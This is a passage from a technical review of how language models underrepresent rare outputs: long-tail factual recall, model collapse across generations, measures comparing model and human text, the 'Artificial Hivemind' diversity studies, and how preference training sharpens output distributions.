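Probabilities sum to one, so the probability missing from rare sentences must have gone to other strings. LeBrun and colleagues did not find that it had gone to common sentences. They next applied up to 30 random edits to each test sentence, each of which swapped, deleted, inserted or replaced a token. This produced 15 million strings, most of them ill-formed. As the number of edits grew, the student went from underestimating the strings' probabilities to estimating them roughly correctly, and then to overestimating them. Even when the teacher assigned two strings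 the same low probability, the student underestimated an intact sentence and overestimated a garbled one. It also overestimated the probability of strings of random tokens.

One would expect this from the log loss, and it fits Hewitt and colleagues' description of a model as the true distribution plus a small, nearly uniform component.

In the last experiment, LeBrun and colleagues increased the target's entropy by raising the teacher's temperature in steps from 0.70 to 1.15, and trained a student on each version. The students' errors were smaller for the higher-entropy languages at nearly every level of rarity. When a student misplaces probability evenly over all strings, the error is smaller if the target is itself more even. The students' perplexity rose from 12 to 291 over the same range, so the students with the highest perplexity matched their targets best.

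### What small models in one family can show

The teacher and students belong to the same family, which makes the task easier than learning a human language. The students still got the tail wrong, so a lack of expressive power cannot be the whole explanation. The direction of the error is fairly robust, since it appeared in two architectures, at several temperatures, and with a teacher that had been pretrained on other text.

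These models are tiny by current standards, so we can't tell from this experiment how much underestimation would remain in a network trained on trillions of tokens. LeBrun and colleagues also point out that their artificial language is probably less structured than a natural one, which they suspect makes it easier to learn. The teacher's rare sentences also include mistakes, such as a news item in which a woman's husband is called Elizabeth. A student that gives such sentences too little probability gets a worse score, although few users would mind.

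Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a much larger teacher and students. Two studies used simpler targets. *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?* (2024) trained networks on strings from randomly generated probabilistic automata, which move between a finite number of states and emit a symbol at each step. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) did the same with random n-gram models, which choose each symbol based on the few before it. Both scored the networks by KL divergence, which cannot measure the error on rare strings separately.

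### Frequent and rare patterns in generated graphs

In *When Graph Language Models Go Beyond Memorization*, Yamada and Sugiyama (2026) examined the head and the tail separately for models that generate graphs. They trained language-model architectures of about 132 million parameters on molecules and proteins written as token sequences. They listed every substructure found in at least 10% of the training graphs, did the same for 1,024 generated graphs, and compared the lists. The head was the most frequent tenth of the substructures listed from the training graphs, and the tail was the least frequent tenth.

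On five small datasets, the patterns missing from the generated list made up 13.2% to 22.0% of the total frequency in the tail, but at most 0.8% in the head or the middle group. Yamada and Sugiyama call this share the missing mass, but it differs from the quantity that the Good–Turing formula estimates.

The tail figures probably overstate the loss. A "tail" pattern here is one that occurs in just over 10% of the training graphs, so it isn't very rare, and it counts as missing if it occurs in 9.9% of the generated graphs. If a pattern occurs in 10.5% of the training graphs and a model reproduces that rate perfectly, the pattern will still fall below the 10% cutoff in about 30% of samples of 1,024 graphs. The measured tail loss would therefore be well above zero even for a perfect model. Yamada and Sugiyama resampled the training graphs to estimate baselines for their overall scores, but not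 for the reruns that produced the tail figures. They also generated the graphs with top-p at 0.95 and top-k at 50, which can remove rare tokens even if the model has learned them.

Sampling noise was also large. On one dataset of 188 molecules, five reruns averaged 13.5%, but an earlier single run had given 50%. When Yamada and Sugiyama used a collection of 3.75 million molecules, the tail figure was 6.9%. A diffusion model, which builds a graph by gradually removing noise, missed 86% of the tail and 47% of the head on the same collection. The language models' errors seem to concentrate on the less frequent patterns, but it is unclear how much of the measured loss is real.

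### Recall of facts by training frequency

Researchers can relate a model's accuracy on factual questions to the number of training documents that could have taught it the answer. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues searched several training corpora for documents that mention both the main entity in a question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

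People given the relevant background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training data, so questions about rare facts were not simply harder. To test for causation, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, then trained it again after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It barely changed on those with few, because the first model had already failed most of them. The experiment therefore confirms that relevant documents affect accuracy, but it is least informative about the rarest facts.

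The counts of relevant documents are also rough. In a manual check of 300 questions, only a third of the matched documents contained enough information to answer the question, so if ten documents are counted as relevant, perhaps only three or four state the fact.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) later confirmed the relationship by following the open model OLMo through training. After about 1.7 trillion tokens, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability that the model recalled it was 0.93. A logarithmic relationship means that going from 10 mentions to 100 helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

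*LMEnt* (2025) introduced models with 170 million to 1 billion parameters, all trained on the same 3.6 billion tokens of Wikipedia, together with an index of every entity in that text. Larger models did better on facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 passages, but size had little effect on rarer facts. This agrees with Kandpal and colleagues, who had extrapolated from BLOOM that a model would need roughly a quadrillion parameters to do well on questions with little support in the training data.

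One proposed reason that models reproduce rare facts poorly is that they forget them during training. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) points out that ordinary training updates every parameter at every step, so text on unrelated subjects can overwrite a fact before it comes up again. As a remedy, it tests adding a large bank of parameters, most of which change only when the model is training on similar documents. However, the largest *LMEnt* model both learned and forgot frequent facts more often than rare ones between checkpoints, so it may never have learned many of the rare facts.

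*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) found something similar when it continued training existing models on updated documents. The models learned new facts about common entities and later forgot them, but they hardly learned new facts about rare entities. In one run of 100 passes over the documents, recall peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed, although perplexity never got worse.

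### Stored facts that a question does not retrieve

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested whether 13 much larger models had stored 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and whether they could recall them. To test storage, the researchers gave a model the original passage, typically about 100 words, cut off just before the answer. A fact counted as stored if the model usually completed the passage correctly or usually answered a question placed at the end of it. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, two from subject to answer and two from answer to subject. A fact counted as recalled only if the model usually got all four right.

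GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall roughly 25–33% of them when they had to answer immediately. For Gemini-3-Pro, the results by popularity were as follows:

| Gemini-3-Pro | Most viewed fifth of pages | Least viewed fifth of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning first | 84.6% | 63.3% |

Letting the model reason before answering raised recall by 20.1 percentage points for the rare facts and 11.3 for the popular ones, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. Answers also became more consistent, so more varied guessing does not explain the gain. Reasoning helped far more often with facts the model had stored than with those it had not.

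Kandpal and colleagues' extrapolation to a quadrillion parameters therefore looks far too pessimistic, at least for facts in Wikipedia. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. The comparison is loose, because the two studies used different questions and Calderon and colleagues could not count training documents for closed models. They measured rarity by page views, which *LMEnt* found predict recall less well than the number of passages mentioning both subject and answer. A little-read Wikipedia article may also have been copied widely across the web. A fact that appears once in an entire corpus, like the birthdays in Kalai and Vempala's theorem, is much rarer than anything Calderon and colleagues tested.

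The results also show that a model's fidelity can depend heavily on the prompt. A model may assign most of the probability to the right answer when prompted with the passage in which a rare fact originally appeared, but almost none when asked a bare question. An evaluation that uses only questions would count the fact as lost knowledge.

### How a rare item disappears over generations

LeBrun and colleagues trained their student models on another model's output. If a student's output were used to train a third model, and that model's output to train a fourth, the loss of rare outputs could build up. This progressive loss, when models are trained repeatedly on model-generated text, is called model collapse.

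Rare outputs can disappear over successive models even if every model reproduces its training data perfectly. Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions a certain rare bird. The first model learns by counting from 1,000 human texts, and each later model learns the same way from 1,000 texts generated by the previous model.

1. The first sample contains no mention of the bird with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%.
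2. In that case the model gives the bird a probability of zero and never writes about it. No later model ever sees it, so it cannot return.
3. If the sample contains one mention, the next generation faces the same 37% risk. If by luck it contains three, the frequency triples and the next risk is only 5%, but later samples can bring it back down.

The bird has disappeared from 53% of such chains after two generations, 73% after five and 84% after ten, even though the procedure doesn't favour common items. Its frequency averaged over all chains stays at one in 1,000, because it has become about six times as frequent in the chains where it survives. If the language had 100 such items, about 84 would disappear within ten generations and the remaining 16 would, on average, take over their share, so a check on the tail's total probability could easily miss the loss.

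Unlike the model in this example, a real network with a softmax output never gives an item a probability of exactly zero, but a probability of one in a billion has nearly the same effect. At 1,000 texts per generation, the item would appear about once in a million generations. Real networks can also generalise, which may let them rebuild a lost item from related ones. However, sampling at a low temperature or with truncation removes rare items much faster than chance does.

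Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse in 2024 in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) reports that they demonstrated it in two simple kinds of generative model and in the language model OPT. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), they distinguished two stages. In early collapse the model loses information about the tail, and in late collapse its output narrows until it no longer resembles the original data. After nine generations, one of their models responded to a passage about church architecture with a list of jackrabbits of various colours.

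### Keeping human data in the mix

In the example, each generation discards all earlier text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected in 2024 that this is unrealistic, because generated text is added to existing human text. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) credits them, along with Kazdan and colleagues, with showing that enough human data prevents or weakens collapse.

In the example, if every model trains on the original 1,000 human texts plus everything written since, a bird that appears in the original texts can never reach a count of zero. Each new batch is also a smaller share of the growing pool, so the bird's frequency changes less each time. Keeping old data can't bring back a bird that the original sample missed, but adding new human text can. If half of each training set is new human writing, those 500 texts have a 39% chance of mentioning the bird, so its disappearance is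 no longer permanent.

It is less clear how much human data is enough. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that small fixed shares appear insufficient and that the required amount is still hard to bound. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) argues that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, and *Context Collapse* cites a theoretical result that 0.1% synthetic data is enough to stop a model from improving.

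These claims conflict less than they seem to, because they use "collapse" to mean different things. A model that stops improving as its dataset grows has a serious problem, but it may still be able to do everything it could before. In the bird example, replacing one human text in 1,000 with a generated one would hardly change the chance that the bird survives. Whether a model keeps producing rare outputs depends on whether human examples of them keep entering the training set.

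### Forecasting the loss from single generations

Fresh data replaces permanent loss with a risk of loss. Measuring that risk by brute force takes a lot of compute because every chain needs a new model in each round. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) proposed forecasting the risk from models trained for only one round.

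Zhang and colleagues train each model on 128 examples. A fixed number are fresh real examples, and the rest come from the previous model, sometimes with random noise added. A chain of models fails if, after six rounds, the model produces the core of a rare group (its most typical members) at less than half its true share. Given the previous model's output shares, they can calculate the exact distribution of the number of rare examples in the next training set. How a model responds to that number has to be measured, so they train many models for a single round on sets with different numbers of rare examples and record what each model produces. They combine the calculation and the measurements to get the probability of moving from any number of rare examples to any other in one round, then chain these probabilities over six rounds to get the risk of failure.

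They fixed the forecasts before running any of the chains used to check them. With a rare group at 5%, 40 real examples per round and noise on all the generated ones, they predicted failure in 25.6% of chains and observed it in 26.4%. At a noise level they had not used for fitting, they predicted 42.6% and observed 44.3%. For nine of the ten kinds of model they tried on two-dimensional data, the average error was between 2.6 and 5.7 percentage points. For the tenth, a diffusion model called DDIM, it was 16.4 points, because the model's response kept changing from round to round, which could not be seen from a single round.

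They also found that counting a rare category can hide its decline. In a test on small images of clothing, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags after six rounds, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Noise had caused the classifier to label other items as bags and had made the real bags look less typical. None of these tests used text, so it is still unknown whether language models respond consistently enough from one generation to the next for such forecasts to work.

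## Comparisons of model text with human text

In the previous section's experiments, researchers knew the target's probabilities or could count facts in an indexed corpus. For most human writing, they have only a sample of texts that people wrote and a sample that a model wrote. Any given rare text will almost certainly appear in neither, so researchers compare the samples by grouping their contents into units that recur, such as words of similar rarity, texts with similar content, or answers that express the same idea. The comparison can detect a loss only if the loss changes how often these units occur.

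### Measures for comparing two collections

The simplest method is to sort words into bins by their frequency in a large reference corpus, then compare the shares of model text and human text that fall in each bin. This reveals a shortage of rare words even when they make up a small part of the text. But it ignores word order, so human text with its words shuffled would match the original exactly. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that frequency curves for single words looked very similar in model-written and human-written collections, but differed more for longer word sequences.

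MAUVE, which Pillutla and colleagues introduced in 2021, compares whole texts. A network turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. An algorithm sorts the embeddings into clusters, and counting the texts in each cluster gives one histogram for the human texts and one for the model's. MAUVE then measures the KL divergence from each histogram to various mixtures of the two and combines the results into a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means the histograms are identical.

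Mixing the human and model distributions keeps the divergences finite when a cluster contains no model text, but it also makes small losses hard to see. Suppose 5% of human texts are of a kind the model never writes, and the model's texts otherwise match the human ones. The KL divergence from the human texts to the model's is infinite, but the divergence from the human texts to an equal mixture of the two is only 0.01 nats. A single score also cannot distinguish human texts that the model never writes from model texts that no person would write.

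Precision and recall measure these errors separately. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, trace the nearest-neighbour version to Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, who使用it for images in 2019, and Le Bronnec and colleagues, who adapted it to text in 2024. The method draws a ball around each human text's embedding that reaches its k-th nearest human neighbour. Precision is the share of model texts that fall inside at least one of these balls. Recall is the share of human texts that fall inside at least one ball drawn the same way around the model texts. A model that repeated one good paragraph would have perfect precision and almost no recall. However, recall ignores how often a model produces each kind of text. If a kind of text makes up 10% of human writing and 0.1% of a model's, it can still count as fully recalled when the sample is large enough.

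The effective number of ideas in a set of answers is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the ideas' shares, after someone has labelled the idea in each answer. It is 4 for four equally common ideas, and about 2.3 if one idea has 85% of the answers and fifteen others have 1% each. The measure thus gives little weight to rare ideas, and a value near 2 could mean either two equally common ideas or one dominant idea with many rare ones. It also depends on how finely the labeller divides ideas, and two sets of answers could have the same effective number without sharing any ideas.

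Many studies skip the grouping and report the average cosine similarity between embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated texts. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked people to rate 90 pairs of answers for similarity in meaning. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.417 with these ratings, compared with 0.606 for a method that matched the answers sentence by sentence.

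Embedding similarity can make models' ideas look narrower than they are, because wording affects embeddings and models write in a more uniform style than people do. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) gives the example of two people who both suggested eating more fruit but phrased it so differently that the similarity was only 0.37. Two of a model's product ideas, a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, had a similarity of 0.71, largely because both came with sensors, tracking and an app.

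### Rare words in model output

Some language models do not generate text one token at a time. A continuous diffusion model starts with noise at every position, gradually refines it into embeddings of words, and chooses the actual words only at the last step. Yang and Pan (2026), in *GRAFT*, compared the output of one such model, ELF, with held-out text from the corpus it was trained on. The results for the largest version, which has 652 million parameters, were as follows:

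| Frequency of the word in English | Share of human text | Share of ELF text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 100 per million words | 66.6% | 69.2% | 1.04 |
| 10 to 100 per million | 21.3% | 22.6% | 1.06 |
| 1 to 10 per million | 8.1% | 5.8% | 0.72 |
| 0.1 to 1 per million | 2.5% | 0.8% | 0.32 |
| Below 0.1 per million | 0.86% | 0.26% | 0.30 |
| Not in the dictionary | 0.66% | 1.35% | 2.05 |

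ELF closely matches human text on common words but produces far fewer rare ones. It replaces some of the missing words with invented strings, as in a news summary about a Barcelona president called "Neyll". Across three model sizes and a range of sampler settings, words rarer than 10 per million appeared at 0.33 to 0.65 times the human rate, and the upper end rose to 0.71 with another random seed. These rates include some faulty text. At the setting where the 105-million-parameter version produced the most rare words, samples with too many invented strings contained 27% of all words but 59% of the rare ones.

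Yang and Pan traced ELF's loss of rare words to averaging. When a position could hold either a rare word or a common one, ELF's training leads it to output an average of their embeddings, which lies closer to the more probable word. In partly noised human text, ELF lost 7% of rare words where the strongest competing word was least probable and 92% where it was most probable. By the last step, the effective number of candidate words per position was 1.02 to 1.05, so raising the temperature at that step had almost no effect.

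GPT-2 draws a token at every step, and for this older model the choice of sampling rule alone makes an enormous difference. These figures are all for the same trained network:

| How GPT-2 chooses each token | Rare words, relative to human text | Words not in the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most probable token | 0.00 | 0.00% |
| Top-k sampling, k = 50 | 0.48 | 0.24% |
| Top-p sampling, p = 0.95 | 0.88 | 1.17% |
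| Temperature 1, no truncation | 1.27 | 3.01% |
| Human text | 1.00 | 0.66% |

Top-p sampling at 0.95, a common truncation setting, halves the number of rare words, even though the network gives them plenty of probability. Without truncation, GPT-2 produces too many rare words and more than four times as many invented strings as people do. LeBrun and colleagues found that models underestimate the probability of rare sentences. That is compatible with this excess of rare words, because their models also overestimated the probability of garbled strings, which are full of odd words. Some setting between top-p at 0.95 and no truncation would match the human rate of rare words, but only because rare words used in the wrong places would offset those missing from the right ones.

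To correct ELF's shortage of rare words, Yang and Pan stop it partway through generation, find rare words that still have substantial probability but less than a common word, and restart with those rare words fixed. Without this correction, three sizes of ELF and a separately developed model called LangFlow produced rare words at between 0.42 and 0.77 times the human rate. With it, they produced them at between 0.82 and 1.10 times that rate. The LangFlow result came after they tuned the number of fixed words. An increase is expected because the method selects words for being rare. Better evidence that the models had represented suitable rare words is that, when scored with GPT-2-large, which took no part in the generation, the fixed words fit their context about as well as rare words in human text do.

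Developers often rate generated text by its perplexity under GPT-2, which would not have revealed any of this. When Yang and Pan raised the number of refinement steps from 16 to 64, perplexity improved from 44.5 to 19.0, while repetition of four-word sequences rose twelvefold.

These networks are small and unlike the models most people use. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) studied somewhat larger ones, comparing base models from before 2023 with instruction-tuned models from up to 2024, including GPT-4o. The newer models' text had a much less varied vocabulary, while human news writing stayed the same over time. Because the newer models differ in both age and post-training, this comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

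### Coverage of human answers

A model can use rare words at the human rate and still leave out whole kinds of answer. Yang and colleagues measure this with response coverage, the share of human answers that have a model answer close to them. They compute it as follows:

1. Split the human answers at random into a reference set and a held-out set of equal size, and sample the same number of answers from the model.
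2. Embed all the answers.
3. For each reference answer, find the distance to its 15th nearest neighbour in the reference set. The median of these distances is the radius.
4. Count the reference answers that have at least one model answer within the radius.
5. Repeat the count with the held-out human answers in place of the model's.

The paper illustrates response coverage, the share of human answers that are close to some model answer, with uses for a rope. Four people suggest "lasso cattle", "lasso cows and steer", "create a swing" and "wear it as a belt". A model suggests "lasso cattle", "create a swing" and "use it as a lash". The model's answers are close to both human lasso answers and the swing answer, but not to the belt answer, so response coverage is 3/4. The in-boundary rate is the share of model answers that are close to some human answer. It is 2/3 here, because no human answer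 is close to the lash.

Low coverage is evidence about the tail, not about departures from consensus. A low in-boundary rate does not show that the answers are bad, because both nonsense and useful ideas that nobody in the sample had thought of can lower it.

Yang and colleagues collected 4,000 human uses for a rope, 1,000 lists of ten words "as different from each other as possible", and 4,435 pieces of Harry Potter fan fiction of 200 to 250 words. They tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The averages were:

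| | Rope uses | Word lists | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response coverage, temperature 0.3 | 0.208 | 0.220 | 0.399 |
| Response coverage, temperature 1.0 | 0.495 | 0.552 | 0.534 |
| Response coverage, held-out people | 0.889 | 0.894 | 0.885 |
| In-boundary rate, temperature 1.0 | 0.917 | 0.969 | 0.959 |
| In-boundary rate, held-out people | 0.900 | 0.930 | 0.899 |

A second sample of people covers about 89% of the first sample's answers, so a perfect model would score about 0.89. At temperature 1.0, the models covered 56% to 62% as much as the second sample did. Their answers were slightly more likely than people's to be close to a reference answer. The models rarely gave strange answers, but their answers were concentrated in the same parts of the human range.

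Yang and colleagues ranked the human answers from central, with many similar answers nearby, to peripheral, with few. People and models both covered peripheral answers less well than central ones, but the drop was larger for models. Each model added to a pool increased coverage by less than the one before, and the pool still covered less than the human sample did, although it contained more answers. The fan fiction that a model covered tended to mention Hogwarts, well-known characters and terms such as Quidditch, and to contain more dialogue. The fan fiction it missed was more likely to contain sentence fragments and characters from outside the books.

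These numbers depend heavily on the radius. For rope uses, averaged over both temperatures, relative coverage was 0.205 with a small radius and 0.595 with a large one, but it stayed below the human level in every case. The embeddings also measure similarity less precisely for stories than for short phrases. Human and language-model judges found 77% of the matched pairs of rope uses clearly similar, but only 32% of the matched fan-fiction pairs had clearly similar events. Even a passage's nearest human-written neighbour had clearly similar events only 42% of the time.

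The human fan fiction also came from a fan site and was not written in response to the researchers' prompt. The researchers gave the models a single bare request for a story and sampled with top-p at 0.9. The gap between human and model fan fiction therefore reflects the combined effects of what the models learned, the prompt and the truncation.

Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 more than doubled coverage on the two shorter tasks but lowered the in-boundary rate. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025), however, found that raising the temperature often reduces recall. Both results are plausible, because the effect probably depends on the starting temperature. Raising a low temperature brings back unlikely answers, but raising it well above 1 gives so much probability to unsuitable tokens that fewer of the answers make sense.

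### The Artificial Hivemind

The best-known claim that models give narrow answers comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They tested more than 70 models, and reported 25 in detail, on 100 open-ended requests based on what real users had asked chatbots. They sampled 50 answers to each request from every model, at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Average similarities between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success, two Qwen models gave the same sentence.

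The paper's leading example was the request "Write a metaphor about time". On a two-dimensional plot, the answers from 25 models appeared to form two clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A language model labeled what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%, and many other comparisons were rarer. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some answers offered several metaphors. Among 2,150 answers from the original study, a river appeared in 90.2% and a weaver in 3.3%.

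The description of two clusters was therefore wrong, but the answers were still not very diverse. Most of the tail came from five models that tended to list several options. The effective number of metaphors was 6.23 across all answers, but 1.86 among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor. Time was also an unusually favourable example for the hivemind claim, because answers about it were among the least diverse across twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues had chosen in advance.

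### What a similarity of 0.8 means

Whether 0.8 is a high similarity depends on how similar the answers would be if the models were not repeating ideas. For reference, Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity between answers to different requests, which is 0.1 to 0.2. But two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas are unrelated. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges that the reference value only shows the scale and is "not a matched baseline for same-prompt convergence".

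Schaeffer and colleagues built a more suitable null baseline from the original study's answers. They took pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified such pairs in two ways, by clustering the embeddings and by having a language model label the ideas:

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
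| To different requests | about 0.11 | about 0.05% |
| To the same request, different ideas (labels) | 0.703 | 20% |
| To the same request, different ideas (clusters) | 0.723 | 32% |

Jiang and colleagues tested a sampling rule meant to increase diversity and found that 61.2% of pairs of answers to the same request had a similarity above 0.8. That is roughly two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The excess similarity is real but much smaller than it appeared against the original reference value, and a similarity above 0.8 is weak evidence that two particular answers share an idea.

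Even a perfect measure of repetition in model text would need a comparison with human text to show that the models had lost anything. Human writers have compared time to a river since antiquity. If about 80% of people asked for a metaphor for time would also choose a river, the models would be matching them well, but if only 20% would, the models would have lost most of the human range. A study therefore needs a human sample to tell whether the models repeat ideas excessively, in addition to the null baseline that helps tell whether similar embeddings mean similar ideas.

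Getting a human sample is harder than it used to be. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online participants but did not use it because they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models. Even when participants write their own answers, their responses to a survey question are not a sample of the training distribution, which also includes textbooks, poems and homework, so they are only a rough guide to what a faithful model would write.

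*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw et al., 2026) compared answers from 23 open-weight models with answers that volunteers had written to the same 390 prompts, in 13 languages, for an open dataset of conversations. The average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people.

For distributional fidelity, the relevant gap is between the similarity of answers from the same model (0.857) and that of answers from different people (0.657). A base model is fitted to the writing of a great many authors, so if a chatbot had kept that variety, sampling it repeatedly would be like asking one person after another. The gap between different models and different people is smaller, at 0.093. Davey and colleagues also compared answers without using embeddings. Answers from the same model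 shared 27.5% of their distinct four-character sequences, against 13.3% for answers from different people, and cutting every answer to 500 characters made almost no difference.

Each prompt had only about three human answers, and neither measure can distinguish repeated ideas from repeated phrasing. The lowest similarities were also misleading, because the smallest models sometimes produced incoherent text in languages other than English, which made their answers look diverse. Basque was the only language in which answers from different models were less alike than answers from different people.

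Qiu and colleagues used 25 measures of content and style to compare models released between 2024 and 2026 from five open-weight families. Over that period, answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while answers from different models became less alike on 14 of 21. On embedding similarity alone, however, different models appeared to be converging. The study had no human sample, so it cannot show whether newer models write more or less like people.

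### Prompts, personas and newer models

Jiang and colleagues tried to increase diversity with min-p sampling, which drops tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. Most pairs of answers remained very similar even at a temperature of 2.0, and they concluded in the original version of their paper that developers would have to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues object that one sampling rule's failure is weak evidence about other methods, especially since human ratings collected by min-p's inventors show no gain in diversity.

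All five rewordings of the metaphor request, tested on twelve topics, spread the answers' embeddings more widely. The strongest one, which assigned the model the role of a poet known for startling imagery, raised the effective rank of the pooled answers from 43.7 to 120.2. Effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions in which the embeddings vary.

The ideas changed less than the embeddings. A language model classified the answers by idea, and under the strongest rewordings the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers it could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The share of answers it could not classify roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%, so the true number of ideas is uncertain.

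Deng and colleagues compared fitness product ideas from 99 people and 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o, after excluding participants who spent more than a tenth of the session away from the survey screen. Each person and each GPT-4o session gave ten ideas, one at a time. For the main comparison, a language model sorted every idea by area of fitness, psychological need and product form, which gives 810 possible combinations. The people covered 208 combinations and GPT-4o covered 89. Embedding measures ranked the groups in the same order but overstated the gap, with a standardised difference two to three times as large.

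Within a session, GPT-4o's ideas were at least as varied as a person's, with each new idea adding about one new category on average for both. But GPT-4o's sessions resembled one another more than people's did, because the model keeps starting from the same place. Deng and colleagues gave each session a randomly chosen persona, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. With these personas, GPT-4o also covered 208 combinations. With personas of famous fitness entrepreneurs, it covered 164.

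The personas made each session somewhat more repetitive, so Deng and colleagues also asked the model to draft ten short ideas, revise them to be bolder and more distinct, and only then write them out in full. In groups of 83, the results were:

| | Combinations covered |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85 |
| GPT-4o with drafting and revision | 152 |
| People | 196 |
| People with drafting and revision | 184 |
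| GPT-4o with personas, drafting and revision | 240 |

GPT-4o can therefore produce a wide range of ideas that it almost never gives in response to a default prompt. For these outputs, sampling with a default prompt greatly underestimates what the network has retained. GPT-4o covered more combinations than people did, but this doesn't show that it matches them, because the count ignores how common each combination is. A model that spread its answers evenly over all 810 combinations would score very well but would be a poor model of human ideas.

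Prompting was less successful in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), which compared teaching material by GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash with human-written material. Prompting for diversity lowered the average embedding similarity of the models' output by 28.0%, but left it 27.3% higher than that of the human material. On a measure of overlapping word sequences, the models' output remained 66.2% more repetitive than the human material. The prompts widened the vocabulary without much changing the kinds of feedback and exercises the models produced.

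More capable models do not necessarily start from a wider range of ideas. Deng and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 reasoning model. They took only the first idea from each session and counted the categories covered by groups of ten. People's ideas covered 14.3 categories on average, GPT-4o's covered 8.7, and GPT-5.6 Sol's covered 4.2. Ten ideas with identical labels would cover 3. Personas still widened the range. Deng and colleagues suspect that newer post-training methods concentrate models on a single preferred answer, but testing this requires comparing the same model before and after post-training.

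## Comparisons of models before and after post-training

Researchers can study how post-training affects rare outputs by sampling the same model before and after a training stage. Both versions have the same architecture, corpus and base training, so these can't explain differences between their outputs. The comparison needs no human sample, but it measures only how far the stage moved the model from its base model, not whether the model moved closer to human writing or further from it.

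Researchers also need to use the same prompts and sampling settings for both versions, which is awkward because a base model may respond to a bare question with more questions. If post-training had several stages, they need copies of the model saved between stages. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured diversity after each step of a controlled training run. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, affected the diversity of next-token predictions and of whole outputs differently from reward-based training. Comparing only the base model with the finished assistant would have mixed these effects. Developers seldom release intermediate copies of their largest models, so nearly all the evidence comes from small open ones.

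### How preference training sharpens a distribution

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the language model to maximise its average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the model it started as. This is the reverse KL, and β sets how strongly it counts. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard solution. If the starting model's distribution is a and the reward is r, the best possible distribution is

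p(y) ∝ a(y) · e^(r(y)/β).

Now suppose that raters like familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this tendency typicality bias and identify it as a pervasive cause of mode collapse. A simple way to represent it is to add α · ln a(y) to the reward, so that an answer scores higher if the starting model already found it likely. The solution then contains a(y) raised to the power 1 + α/β. For four equally good answers and α = 0.2, the results are:

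| | Starting model | β = 0.1 (third power) | β = 0.05 (fifth power) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.50 | 0.804 | 0.926 |
| Answer B | 0.30 | 0.174 | 0.072 |
| Answer C | 0.15 | 0.022 | 0.002 |
| Answer D | 0.05 | 0.0008 | 0.000009 |

Each value in the middle column is the starting probability cubed, then divided by the sum of the cubes, 0.1555. Answer D becomes 62 times less likely, although no rater thought it worse than the others except in familiarity. Halving β makes D more than 5,000 times less likely than it was at the start.

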